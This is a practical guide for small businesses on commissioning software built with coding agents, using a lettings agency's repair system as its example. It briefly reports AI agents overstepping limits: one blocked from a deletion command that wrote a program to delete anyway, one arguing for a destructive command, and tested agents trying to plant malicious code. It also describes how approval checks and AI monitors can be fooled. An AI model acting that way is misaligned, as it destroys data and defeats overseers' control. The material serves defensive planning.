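| AI feature reads a new repair email | Nothing to undo in the mailbox | The tenant, whose text goes to the AI provider | Free |
| AI feature drafts a work order | Yes, staff delete the draft | Nobody outside the office | Free |
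| Coding agent edits and runs code on the test copy | Yes, from the previous version | Nobody, as the data is invented | Free |
| Coding agent adds outside code to the test copy | Yes, until the release | Possibly all tenants after the release | Logged |
| System sends a standard reply to a tenant's address on file | No | One tenant, who may need a correction | Logged |
| System sends a tenant a reply in the AI's own words | No | One tenant, who may act on a false promise | Approved |
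| System sends a work order to a contractor | Only until the contractor sets off | Tenant, landlord and contractor; a call-out fee or more | Approved |
| Coding agent connects to a website outside its permitted list | No, if it sends data | The developer and the agency; possibly the whole code | Approved |

The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026), a guide for small businesses, is stricter about emails. It recommends human approval whenever an AI agent emails a customer, makes a payment or deletes a file. This is sensible for an agent that writes its own messages and picks the recipients. An agent sending the agency's standard replies can do neither, and asking staff to approve each reply would give them more requests to click through.

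An action that is harmless once may be serious if the AI repeats it 400 times, so the developer can set an enforced limit, such as 20 standard replies an hour, after which the system stops and asks for approval. Who approves an action can also depend on its cost. A member of staff might approve a work order for a dripping tap, while the owner approves a new boiler.

Deleting a tenant's repair history isn't in the table because neither AI has the power to do it. Removing a power is safer than requiring approval for a particular command, because an AI may find another way to do the same thing. Grigorev described a post about a coding agent that was blocked from running a deletion command, so it wrote and ran a small program that did the same thing.

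A log helps only if someone reads it. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. At the agency, one staff member could review the week's standard replies every Friday, and the code reader could check the list of added outside code at each release review.

### Who should decide which acts need approval

NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies advise that a system's designers or operators, not the AI, should decide in advance when human approval is required. They recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval where mistakes could do serious harm, such as when an agent deletes critical records.

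An AI that misunderstands an action will probably also misjudge its risk. If the agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only the test copy, it would have classed the action as low-risk and gone ahead without asking. An attacker who can trick an AI into sending data may also be able to convince it that the message needs no approval. A separate AI check such as auto mode is less exposed to this, but a model still makes the judgement, so the agency's list of approved actions should apply whatever the check decides.

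Rules that people write in advance can be poor too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise the same simulated day of an AI agent's work, in which seven actions went beyond the assigned task. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automated review that passed doubtful actions to them, and others wrote four standing rules beforehand. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, report that among 113 participants, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and that people approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. The day seems to have had only 18 actions, too few to test the fatigue that builds up over hundreds of requests. But the result suggests that a short list of approvals won't protect the agency if its rules are too loose or staff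 approve the wrong things.

### What the person needs to see

Many approval requests contain too little information for a good decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most requests in real products show only a raw command on a single line. Even a short command can be hard to judge. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine but permits whatever code is inside the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives this example, found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 290 incident reports it analysed.

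The request should therefore describe the effect of the act. For a work order, the member of staff needs to see:

- the tenant's original email beside the draft
- the contractor's name and the exact message, including any details about the tenant
- the likely cost and the landlord's spending limit
- whether the agency can cancel, and until when

Before approving a command, the developer needs to know whether it affects the test copy or the live system, which items it will change or delete, and whether a separate backup exists.

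As far as possible, these facts should come from ordinary code and the agency's records, because an AI that has misunderstood the job will describe it wrongly. Claude Code, for example, made a plausible argument for the wrong action when it told Grigorev that the "destroy" command would be cleaner and simpler. In auto mode, Anthropic similarly hides the agent's explanations from the AI that checks its actions, so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision.

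The approval should apply only to what the person saw. If the draft changes afterwards, the person should have to approve it again. The system also shouldn't offer to approve all future work orders just because someone has approved the last thirty. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

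### Whether approval is too slow, or the approver can't judge

Approval takes the agency little time if the list is short. If 20 work orders a day take half a minute each, staff spend ten minutes on something that used to take two people much of the morning. The delay matters more at night, when a burst pipe can't wait until the office opens. The standard reply can give tenants an emergency phone number, so that urgent repairs don't depend on someone approving an email.

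A more serious objection, which also applies to release reviews, is that the approver may not understand what they are approving. This is largely right about technical commands, where the owner's consent would add nothing. Expertise doesn't solve the problem, since Grigorev knew Terraform well enough to teach it. Awareness of the risk doesn't solve it either. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, as the researchers suggest, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

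The objection is much weaker for work orders. The agency's staff know the properties and contractors and can tell that a flat with electric heating doesn't need a gas engineer. Each approval should therefore go to someone who understands the action, so staff should approve work orders and the developer should approve commands. If nobody available can judge an action, the developer should remove the AI's ability to take it.

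## Buying software when the buyer cannot read code

The agency's owner can judge a work order but not the code that produces it, yet she has to order, accept and pay for the repair system. If a fault exposes the tenants' records, the agency will have to explain the leak to 400 households. The developer decides how much work to put into preventing that leak, and the finished product looks much the same however much they do.

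This also affects prices. Suppose two developers quote for the repair system, and the higher quote includes two days of checking who can see each record. If both quotes list the same functions, the owner will reasonably pick the cheaper one. A careful developer who keeps losing work this way has a reason to drop the checks. To avoid this, the owner has to ask for specific safeguards and for evidence that they exist.

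In DSIT's official survey, only 22% of businesses said they considered security to a large extent when they bought new software. Another 38% said it wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies. That is reasonable for a well-known accounts package with thousands of other users, but not for software that a two-person firm writes for one client.

Formal checks on suppliers are rarer still. 15% of businesses review the security risks from their immediate suppliers, ranging from 12% of micro businesses to 48% of large ones, and 6% look further down the supply chain. About 11% require suppliers to hold any certificate or accreditation, and 3% require Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for five basic controls such as firewalls and prompt updates. A firm can reasonably ask a developer for this certificate, since a badly protected laptop may hold clients' keys,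 but none of the five controls shows whether one tenant can open another's repair records.

A buyer who asks about security also has to be willing to reject the software. A medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT's interviewers that it had pointed out the lack of multi-factor authentication (a second step at login) in a new customer database, but adopted the database anyway.

### An experiment with hired freelancers

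Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested what happens when a client asks for security. They posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers through Freelancer.com. Each freelancer had to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photos, which meant storing users' passwords.

The researchers told about half the freelancers to store the passwords securely and didn't mention security to the rest. They also offered some €100 and others €200. A developer should store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can directly turn back into the original. The table shows how many freelancers stored only hashes in the first version they delivered. It leaves out one who suspected the job was a study.

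| What the client asked for and offered | Freelancers | Stored hashed passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage, €200 | 12 | 8 |
| Secure storage, €100 | 9 | 5 |
| No mention of security, €200 | 10 | 3 |
| No mention of security, €100 | 11 | 1 |

Of the freelancers who received the request, 62% hashed the passwords, compared with 19% of those who did not. Several freelancers said that clients should include security in the task description.

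The effect of pay on security is less clear. Half of those paid €200 hashed the passwords, compared with 30% of those paid €100, but with so few people this could be due to chance. Pay did affect whether freelancers took the job. When the offer asked for secure storage, 11 of 31 accepted it at €100 and 14 of 20 at €200. An owner who asks for security at the lowest price may therefore find fewer developers willing to do the work.

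The researchers also acted as a client who knows little about security. If they could read the passwords in the database, they asked the freelancer to store them securely, but they accepted anything that looked scrambled. Eighteen freelancers got this second request. Half of them handled it in about three hours or less, and one asked for another €20.

By the end, all 43 freelancers had delivered work that this client would accept. Fourteen had used methods that the researchers scored zero for security. Eight of those 14 had used Base64, which only rewrites text in different characters, so anyone can reverse it. Another 17 had hashed the passwords but scored four or less out of seven, often because they had used MD5, the outdated method from the code review experiment. Only 12 scored five or six. An owner who looked at the database could easily have approved all 43.

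Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment but told the freelancers that it was a study. Of those asked to store the passwords securely, 15 of 22 did so, compared with 5 of 21 of those not asked. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that a client should ask for security, at least for passwords.

### Freelancers who use AI

Both experiments took place before coding agents existed. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), one of whom had led the 2019 study, studied password storage again, this time with AI assistants. They tested 80 freelance developers online and 21 students in a laboratory. They found that explicit security instructions could still lead to more secure results, and that AI tools were not enough without them.

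*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a smaller study of 15 professional software engineers, similarly found that AI assistants left security incomplete unless someone explicitly told them to address it.

But a general request may not be enough. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 developers, mainly through Freelancer.com, to set up a secure connection to a server and to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's consent. Each developer did one job with GitHub's Copilot and the other without AI. All knew that the researchers would judge the security of their code.

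Copilot helped the developers write code that worked, but it didn't significantly improve security or make their code fully secure. Only two of them mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure. When the researchers later gave Copilot specific security requests, it avoided some of the mistakes but not all. Copilot was running GPT-4o, which is much weaker than today's models, so a current tool might do better.

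A developer can promise the owner secure software in good faith and still deliver software that is not secure, so the order should describe results that someone can check.

### What to put in the order

The table below gives sample wording for five clauses, covering the access list, the coding agent's limits, account ownership, the release review and two basic tests. A solicitor should fit the wording to the rest of the contract.

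| Clause | What would prove it |
|---|---|
| "Before work starts and before each release, the developer will list every AI tool used on the project, what it can read, change, send or delete, and which of the agency's data it receives. No new tool will receive that data without the agency's written consent." | The dated list, which the owner compares with the providers' settings while the developer shares a screen |
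| "Coding agents will work only on a test copy with invented data. They will have no access to credentials for the live system or its backups." | The owner watches the developer try, from the space where the agent runs, to view one live record. The attempt fails. |
| "The agency will own the hosting, domain and backup accounts. The developer will use a separate login that the agency can withdraw at any time." | The owner logs in without help, and finds her own name, payment card and recovery email on each account |
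| "Before each release, [name], who did not write the code under review, will check its security against the agreed list. Nothing will go live without the owner's written approval." | The reviewer's written answers, with the date, the version number and any faults found and fixed |
| "Private pages will require a login, and no tenant will be able to view, change or delete another tenant's data. The developer will correct any failure at no charge." | The owner's tests, plus the code reader's answer on requests that the pages send in the background |

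The first clause provides for disclosure of the developer's AI tools rather than a ban, because a ban might only lead the developer to hide their use, as it might with the agency's own staff.

The domain is the system's web address. Whoever controls it can send visitors to a different site, and if the developer registered it, the agency could lose it in a dispute. Owning the accounts also makes the agency responsible for securing them. A thief who gets the owner's login gets everything, so she should turn on multi-factor authentication for all three accounts.

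If the system stores passwords, the order can also require the developer to use the password storage built into a well-known framework (a ready-made base for building software). Naiakshina and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with students, some of whom used a framework with good password storage built in. Among the students who added any security, all but one of those using that framework got the highest score anyone achieved. The others had to put the protection together themselves, and their scores varied widely.

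Clauses like these are hard to enforce against a two-person firm. A court case could cost more than the software, and the developer may have little money to pay damages. The owner is better off if she still holds part of the fee. She can make the last payment due when the system passes the tests rather than on the launch date, so that the developer doesn't lose money by reporting a problem.

### The legal minimum when a developer handles personal data

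Data protection law already requires part of this contract. Under the UK GDPR, the agency is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use its tenants' data. A developer who handles the data on the agency's behalf is a "processor", and anyone who maintains the live system will probably count as one. A controller may use only processors who offer "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate security measures (*Article 28 GDPR*, the law firm Fieldfisher's copy of the text).

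The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists what the contract must contain. It must describe the data, the people it concerns, the purpose and the duration. For the repair system, this could be a single paragraph about tenants' contact details and repair emails, which the developer may handle for as long as it maintains the system. The contract also needs terms on:

- using the data only as the agency directs in writing
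- confidentiality
- appropriate security measures
- other processors that the developer brings in
- tenants' rights over their data
- help for the agency in meeting its own duties
- what happens to the data when the contract ends
- audits and inspections

The audit term is useful to an owner who can't read code because it can give her the right to send in someone who can.

The agency's access list shows that the AI feature uses the developer's account, so the AI provider is probably a "sub-processor", meaning another processor that the developer has brought in. ICO's *What needs to be included in the contract?* explains that the developer needs the agency's written authorisation to use a sub-processor. The authorisation can be for one named company or general. If it is general, the developer must tell the agency about later changes. A developer who pastes a tenant's details into an unapproved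 chatbot may be breaking this rule.

The developer must also bind the AI provider to the same data protection duties. *Controller and processor*, the official text of this part of the law, keeps the developer fully liable to the agency if the provider fails to meet them. A two-person firm can't negotiate terms with a large AI company, so it will have to rely on the standard terms. The owner should ask for a copy and check that they cover the type of account the developer uses, since a personal account may have different terms from a business one.

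The agency still has the main responsibility, since the ICO says that controllers are primarily responsible for overall compliance. The rules are similar in the EU, where *A Practical Guide to Controller-Processor Contracts*, from the Irish Data Protection Commission, describes the same duty to have a binding contract.

### What the UK's software code asks of suppliers

The law gives little detail on how to build secure software. DSIT's *Software Security Code of Practice* (2025) is more detailed but voluntary, with 14 principles for firms that sell software to other organisations. DSIT considers the principles achievable for firms of any size. A firm that both develops and sells software should follow all 14.

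Several of the principles would help the agency. The supplier should test software and updates before sending them out, keep track of third-party code, and provide security updates promptly. It should say what support it offers, give at least a year's notice before ending it, and tell customers about notable incidents. It should also protect the "build environment", where it turns code into finished software. DSIT says this should be separate from where people write and test code, but a two-person firm may use the same laptop for both, with a coding agent running on it.

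None of the 14 principles mentions AI, so the agency still needs its clauses on AI tools and live credentials. DSIT refers suppliers to a separate code for AI.

Buyers can use the code of practice in negotiations and contracts. DSIT also provides a self-assessment form that suppliers can share with customers. A completed form is fairly weak evidence because the developer is assessing its own work, but it is useful for the owner to learn which questions the developer can't answer. The owner may have to introduce the developer to the code of practice. Only 21% of micro businesses in DSIT's survey had heard of it, though developers may know it better than other small firms do.

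### Checks an owner can make in an hour

The owner can make four checks herself, with the developer on a video call. A good time is just before the first release, when the live database exists but holds no real tenants. The day before the call, she should create two invented tenants on the test copy and add an invented repair to the live database, including a phrase she'll recognise, such as "purple kettle". She should also ask the developer for a list of every web address in the system.

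She can start by opening a private browser window and, without logging in, pasting in the address of each private page on the list, including those of photos and downloadable files. She should get a login page or a refusal every time. A few weeks after the release, she can also search Google for "site:" followed by the system's address, since RedAccess found thousands of open apps through ordinary search engines. Any tenant's details in the results would be an emergency. Finding nothing proves little, because Google may not have found the pages yet.

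The next check repeats the test in which Maya opened her neighbour's repair, using the two invented tenants. If one tenant cannot open the other's repair, the owner should confirm that the tenant who reported it still can, because a page that is broken for everyone would also seem to pass.

To test the backup, she asks the developer to restore last night's copy from the second provider into a new, empty database and show her the purple kettle. She notes how long the restore takes and how old the newest record is, so she knows roughly how much work the agency would lose in an accident. If she repeats this check after tenants' data has arrived, the restored copy has to be somewhere the coding agent can't reach, and the developer should delete it afterwards.

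Last, she withdraws the developer's access by logging into the hosting account and turning off the developer's login and every key the developer has created for that account. The developer then tries to log in and to use an old key, and both attempts should fail. The repair system should keep running. If it stops, it was relying on one of the developer's own keys and would also have stopped when the agency changed developers. If the owner can't find the right setting without the developer's help, she has failed the check herself and should write down the steps.

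These checks cover some of the most damaging faults, but they don't show what happens inside the code. The owner can't tell from the login page how the system stores passwords, and the freelancer experiment shows that she would learn little from a glance at the database.

### When to pay an outside reviewer

The developer's business partner can answer some of these questions at little extra cost. An outside reviewer makes more sense if the developer works alone, or if strangers can reach the software over the internet and it holds data that could hurt people if it leaked. The repair system, which holds notes about spare keys, meets the second condition. The owner should buy a review for the first release and for any later one that changes logins, who can see what, or what the AI feature may do, but not for a cosmetic change such as a new logo.

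She should be careful about what kind of audit she orders. In DSIT's survey, 18% of businesses had carried out a "cyber security vulnerability audit" in the past year. The most common items in these audits were whether the firm had a security strategy (77%) and whether all board members took part in discussing it (65%). An auditor could check both without examining the repair system.

Another 13% of businesses had used penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system to see what gets through. This can show what an outsider could do, but a tester who sees only the running software may not learn how it stores passwords. A code review can answer that. For a system this small, one person may be able to do both, if the order asks for:

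- a review of one numbered version, with access to its code and the test copy but not the live system
- an attempt to read, change or delete one invented tenant's data while logged in as another
- answers on how the system stores passwords and whether a tenant's email could run as a program in a staff member's browser
- a comparison of the AI feature's actual permissions with the access list
- a report that describes the possible harm in plain words and lets the developer reproduce each fault
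- a second look after the developer has fixed the faults

Reviewers often charge by the day, so the price depends mainly on how much code there is and how many questions the owner asks. She can send the same one-page order to two or three reviewers and compare their quotes. A very low quote may cover only an automated scan, so she should ask who will read the code and for how long. If all the quotes are too high, she can limit the order to the logins, the rules on who sees what, and the page that displays tenants' emails. An agency that already pays a security provider can ask whether the provider reviews code and, if so, request a quote.

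The owner should choose and pay the reviewer herself, because a reviewer who depends on the developer for work has a reason to be lenient. Even a good reviewer will miss some faults, so the owner should also ask which parts of the system the reviewer didn't examine and mark them "don't know" on the review list.

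## How much a small firm needs to do

Outside reviews, separate backups and weekly log checks all cost money or take time, and few small firms can do all of them for every piece of software they order. A firm can decide how much to do by considering how much harm the AI could cause, whether anyone could undo that harm, and how much the AI can access. The number of employees is a poor guide to any of these.

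### A clinic with three staff and a sign maker with fifty

Suppose a sign maker with fifty employees orders a tool that uses the firm's product manuals to answer staff questions, such as which vinyl lasts longest outdoors. The tool holds no personal data and can't change anything. A wrong answer might waste a few hundred pounds' worth of material, which the firm can replace.

A counselling clinic with three staff orders a booking system with an AI feature that reads clients' messages, moves their appointments and sends confirmations without anyone at the clinic checking them. If a confirmation goes to an old address, a violent former partner could learn when and where the client will be. The clinic can't take that message back, so it needs much stronger safeguards than the sign maker does, although it has less money and nobody to spare for the work.

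This is hard on the clinic, but a firm that can't afford the safeguards for a powerful AI feature can order a weaker one, or none. Ordinary code can show the clinic's clients the open appointments and send a fixed reminder to a number they have confirmed, without an AI reading anything.

The sign maker may also need more precautions than it seems to. If the developer's coding agent can find a key to a hosting account that also holds the payroll, the agent can reach fifty people's bank details.

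Being small doesn't hide a firm from attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that criminals now run cheap AI tools that look for easy openings, such as leaked credentials and badly configured systems. These tools can find a clinic's open database as easily as a large company's.

Data protection law is similarly proportionate. Article 32 of the GDPR, in both its UK and EU versions, requires security "appropriate to the risk". A firm has to consider current technology, the cost of the measures, what it does with the data, and how likely and how severe the harm to people could be. Headcount isn't a listed factor, but cost is, so the clinic needn't buy everything a hospital would. The relevant risk is to the clinic's clients, not to its profits. Article 32 also mentions the ability to restore data after an incident and regular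 testing of security measures, so the owner's backup test has some legal value too.

### Three levels of safeguards

The table sorts software into three levels by what its AI can do. Each level includes the measures from the levels above it in the table.

| Level | What the AI can do | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has no personal data and no power to act | A one-page access list; a separate account for each AI; a coding agent that works only on a test copy; a backup that no AI can delete; a short release review |
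| 2 | It reads personal data, or it writes drafts that a person checks | Access to only the data the task needs; a data protection contract; a full release review by someone who didn't write the code; an outside reviewer if strangers can reach the software and a leak could hurt someone |
| 3 | It can move money, delete records or send messages that nobody checks first | Enforced limits on amounts, recipients and numbers; a person's approval for anything beyond them; a log that someone reads every week; a tested way to switch the AI off; an outside review whenever its powers change |

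The most powerful entry on the access list decides the level, even if the AI's task doesn't need that power.

As first ordered, the lettings agency's repair system is at level 2, because its AI feature reads tenants' emails and staff check every draft. The coding agent started at level 3 and dropped to level 1 when the developer moved it to a test copy without live keys. The code it writes still ends up on the live system, so the release review has to match the level of the finished software.

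If the agency lets the system send standard replies by itself, it moves to level 3. The developer has already done much of the extra work, because ordinary code picks the recipient and stops the system after 20 replies an hour. The agency still has to read the log, test the off switch and pay for a review of the change.

The levels are only a rough guide. An AI that picks one of six standard replies and an AI that pays contractors are both at level 3, though the first could do far less damage. Within that level, the owner should spend most on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

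### When to leave out the AI, or not build at all

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises firms to consider whether they need AI for a task. It also says an agent isn't ready for use if the firm can't understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies suggest looking at other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks.

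The agency's owner could start by reading last month's repair emails. Ordinary code can match most senders to a property by their email address. A web form can include a box for water coming through the ceiling and mark the job as urgent if the tenant ticks it. The AI adds little if most tenants would use the form, but it is more useful if many will keep sending long emails that describe two faults and also mention a holiday.

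Some jobs are better done without AI, even when it could do them. Ordinary code can delete old repair records on a fixed date. An AI could read a plumber's invoice and draft the payment, but a member of staff should make the payment through the bank.

The agency shouldn't commission software if a product on sale does nearly the same job, if it has no money for maintenance, or if it can't afford the measures for the level it wants. Custom software needs updates for as long as it runs, and the developer may move on to other work after a year or two.

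### What three guides ask for

A small firm looking for official advice on AI will find texts written for very different readers. The table compares three from 2026. NCSC-NZ and five other agencies published the first in May. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the second, dated January, with NCSC-NZ and an Australian small-business council. The Cyber Readiness Institute, a non-profit, published the third in March.

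| | Six-agency guidance | Australian and New Zealand guide | Non-profit's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Small businesses that use cloud AI tools | Small and medium businesses that use AI agents |
| A person involved in high-stakes decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on access | Yes, in detail | Briefly, mainly by staff role | Yes |
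| Checks on suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring for unusual behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preparation for incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A list of AI agents in use | Yes | No | Yes |
| Credentials that expire | Yes | No | Yes |

The five measures that appear in all three guides are a reasonable core for a small firm, although what they involve differs from guide to guide. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate describes preparing for an incident as knowing the process for handling one. The six agencies want firms to develop and test procedures to detect, contain and recover from an attack on an AI agent.

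Much of the six-agency guidance needs specialists to carry it out. For example, it recommends giving each agent a cryptographic identity, having a team attack the agent in simulations, and monitoring its internal reasoning. The agency's developer can manage simpler versions, such as giving each AI a separate account and sending a hostile email to the test copy.

The two small-business guides are much easier to follow. The Australian Signals Directorate has a nine-point checklist that includes knowing who owns the data and whether the supplier will train AI models on it. The Cyber Readiness Institute adds good questions for suppliers, such as whether the agent has its own login and whether the customer can permanently delete something from its memory. But neither guide mentions backups, which largely determined how much data PocketOS and DataTalks.Club permanently lost.

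The Cyber Readiness Institute also tells firms to look for a SOC 2 Type II certificate, which shows that an independent auditor has checked that a supplier's security measures work over a period of time. Firms can reasonably ask an AI provider or hosting company for one, but a two-person developer is unlikely to have it.

None of the three guides covers a firm that orders software from a developer who uses a coding agent. They discuss how to choose an AI supplier, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists terms for a chatbot contract, including notice of data breaches. The agency commissioning the software could ask its AI provider every recommended question and still not learn that the developer's laptop had a key to its live database. It would need the access list and the contract clauses to find that out.

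### The NCSC's interim advice

The NCSC published further advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents had taken unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that researchers in one government-backed assessment found 19 cases across 10 test runs in which agents took actions involving real people or organisations. The most serious was an attempt to put malicious code into an open-source project. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports that one of the project's maintainers caught it. The testers had switched off the models' usual safeguards and left internet access open, so these cases don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter such behaviour.

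ICAEW says the advice also covers small organisations, but Turner writes in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that it is mainly for whoever builds the environment in which agents run. For the agency, that is the developer.

The NCSC says firms should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs. A person can approve its actions beforehand, watch and step in, or let it work without review. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight and technically enforced limits. It also says agents should always run in an isolated environment. Turner describes a four-level scale for restricting an agent's network access, from no restrictions to no outside connections and a model that runs on the firm's own machines. The agency's coding agent, which can open only listed websites, falls between those two levels.

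Two of the NCSC's suggestions cost a small firm almost nothing. The first is to run an agent only during office hours until its limits have proved reliable. For the first month, the agency could let the system send standard replies only from nine to five, when someone would notice a strange one. The second is to make sure the firm can stop an agent at once, which may require cutting its network access as well as closing the program. The agency's access list already shows who can cut off each system.

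### Working out whether the measures pay

As an invented example, suppose the safeguards for the repair system cost £1,200 a year: £450 for a day of the developer's time, £600 for a day of outside code review and £150 for storage with a second backup provider. Suppose also that a serious leak or deletion would cost the agency £40,000 in lost working time, legal advice and lost business from landlords who leave.

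The measures pay for themselves if they reduce the expected yearly loss by more than they cost:

reduction in the yearly chance × £40,000 > £1,200

Dividing £1,200 by £40,000 gives 0.03, so the measures have to cut the yearly chance of the loss by more than three percentage points, for example from 5% to below 2%. If the chance was only 2% to begin with, even perfect measures would cost more than they save on average.

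The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Cost £1,200, loss £40,000 | 3 percentage points |
| The same, plus £300 for the owner's own time | 3.75 points |
| Cost £1,200, loss £10,000 | 12 points |
| Cost £1,200, loss £195,000 | 0.6 points |

Firms easily forget to budget for their own time. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx says monitoring AI agents the way firms monitor users is "the part nobody budgets for".

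The £195,000 is the average cost of a "significant" cyber incident, according to a 2026 UK government press release. Large organisations may push up that average, so the agency shouldn't assume it would lose as much. Half of small businesses had a breach or attack in the past year, according to the same press release, but many attacks do little or no damage, so the agency shouldn't use 50% as the chance of a significant incident in the sum.

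Nobody has measured how likely an AI is to cause a £40,000 loss at a firm like the agency, but the owner can still consider whether a three-percentage-point cut is believable. That would mean three fewer such losses a year among 100 similar agencies. This seems plausible while the coding agent can delete both the live database and its only backup, but less so once the developer has fixed that problem.

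For that reason, it helps to compare costs and benefits for each measure separately. Withdrawing the old hosting token might take an hour and cost £60, so it would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a loss by 0.15 percentage points. The outside review would have to cut it by 1.5 points. A backup makes a loss smaller rather than less likely. If the yearly chance of a deletion is 5% and a backup reduces the cost from £40,000 to £5,000, it saves an average of £1,750 a year.

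A £40,000 loss could close a small agency, so it may be worth paying more for protection than the average loss would justify, as people do when they buy insurance. The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone outside the agency. If a burglar uses a leaked note about a spare key, most of the harm falls on the tenant. Similarly, the counselling clinic might lose very little money from a misdirected message that puts a client in danger. A firm can therefore use the calculation to justify extra measures, but not to justify doing less than Article 32 requires.

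### Evidence that short lists help

There is some evidence that a short list of security measures helps small organisations, but it comes from general cyber security. The best-known example is the Cyber Essentials certificate. According to the NCSC, organisations that hold it are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without it. The figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with the certificate. The UK's cyber security minister said in a speech that the government could "now prove" the scheme worked.

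The figure doesn't prove this, because careful organisations are more likely to choose to certify. Suppose the certificate had no effect, and that careful firms had a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms a 5% chance. If only careful firms certified, and a quarter of the uncertified firms were careful too, certified firms would claim at a rate of 1% and uncertified firms at 4%. The certificate would then appear to cut claims by 75%.

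Careless firms would have to be about sixteen times as likely to claim as careful ones to produce a 92% gap in the same way. That is a large difference, so some of the effect is probably real. But other things may also affect whether a firm claims. For example, a firm that received its insurance free may forget that it is insured.

According to the summary in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*, the scheme protects organisations of all sizes. The government also published an independent evaluation of it, based on research done in 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified*. SC Media UK quotes the head of a security company, who concluded from the evaluation that certified businesses are more aware of cyber risks and feel better prepared. Feeling better prepared has some value, but it doesn't show that these businesses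 have fewer breaches.

A certificate doesn't rule out a breach either. Beacon, which supplies customer database software to more than 1,000 charities and other organisations, had the stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, and an international security certificate. In August 2026 it told customers that someone had used stolen credentials to get into its systems. ICAEW reports that the intruder probably downloaded all the customer data from backups. The agency's second backup therefore needs its own strong login.

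The NCSC has also tested how to get small firms to act. In *Motivating small organisations to take action*, researchers gave 67 businesses with fewer than ten employees two weeks to complete as many of about 17 security tasks as they liked. One group received the NCSC's existing guide for small businesses. Another received new advice that broke each task into steps. A third group received the same kind of advice in an online toolkit, where firms could mark steps as done and earn rewards.

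| What the businesses received | Average steps completed |
|---|---|
| Existing guide | 1.38 |
| New step-by-step advice | 1.48 |
| Toolkit with progress marks and rewards | 4.00 |

Breaking the advice into steps made almost no difference by itself. People who used the toolkit completed nearly three times as many steps, but still less than a quarter of the total. The researchers paid the participants and relied on them to report what they had done.

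In a later trial with unpaid users, those who completed at least one of the roughly 30 steps completed 7.9 on average, or about 26%. Many of them were already interested in security. In a separate check, an adviser examined 133 steps that six very small businesses had marked as done and found that 93% were correct. So small firms can do this kind of work properly when they get round to it. The NCSC assumed that each correct step made a business safer, but didn't measure whether the businesses had fewer incidents.

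Neither Cyber Essentials nor the toolkit trials tested controls on AI, so they don't show whether moving a coding agent to a test copy or having a person approve an AI's drafts would prevent harm. The toolkit's steps covered things like email accounts, password managers and devices.

### Too much for small firms, or too cautious

Small firms may not do even the measures at level 1. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a Cyber Essentials certificate by early 2024, fewer than 1% of the more than five million that could. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports a rise of almost 20% in a year, but from a very low base. In *AI cyber threats*, a letter from April 2026, Kendall and Jarvis recommended the certificate to all businesses and the toolkit to smaller ones. An owner who has done neither is unlikely to start with an access list for her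 developer's coding agent.

Others could object that the official advice is already too demanding. The six agencies say that organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would stop the firm from letting an AI answer tenants at all, even with six fixed replies. Two members of staff would still spend much of each morning on repair emails, and people also send messages to the wrong address when they are tired.

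A strict reading of the advice is probably too cautious for the agency's standard replies. The advice is aimed mainly at organisations such as government departments and power companies, where an AI agent's mistake could affect thousands of people. The developer's enforced limits also keep the possible harm small. The same advice seems about right for the clinic's unchecked confirmations.

The evidence on what small firms actually do is harder to dismiss. If they complete only a quarter of a list, the order of the list matters a great deal. It should begin with measures that keep working after everyone has forgotten about them, and leave monitoring and log reading until later. For a firm like the agency, the first four would be:

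1. The developer removes all live keys from the place where the coding agent runs, and withdraws the old ones.
2. The developer sends backups to a second provider, under a login that no AI can use, and restores one to check that it works.
3. The developer removes the AI feature's power to send, delete or pay.
4. The owner logs in as one invented tenant and tries to open another's records.

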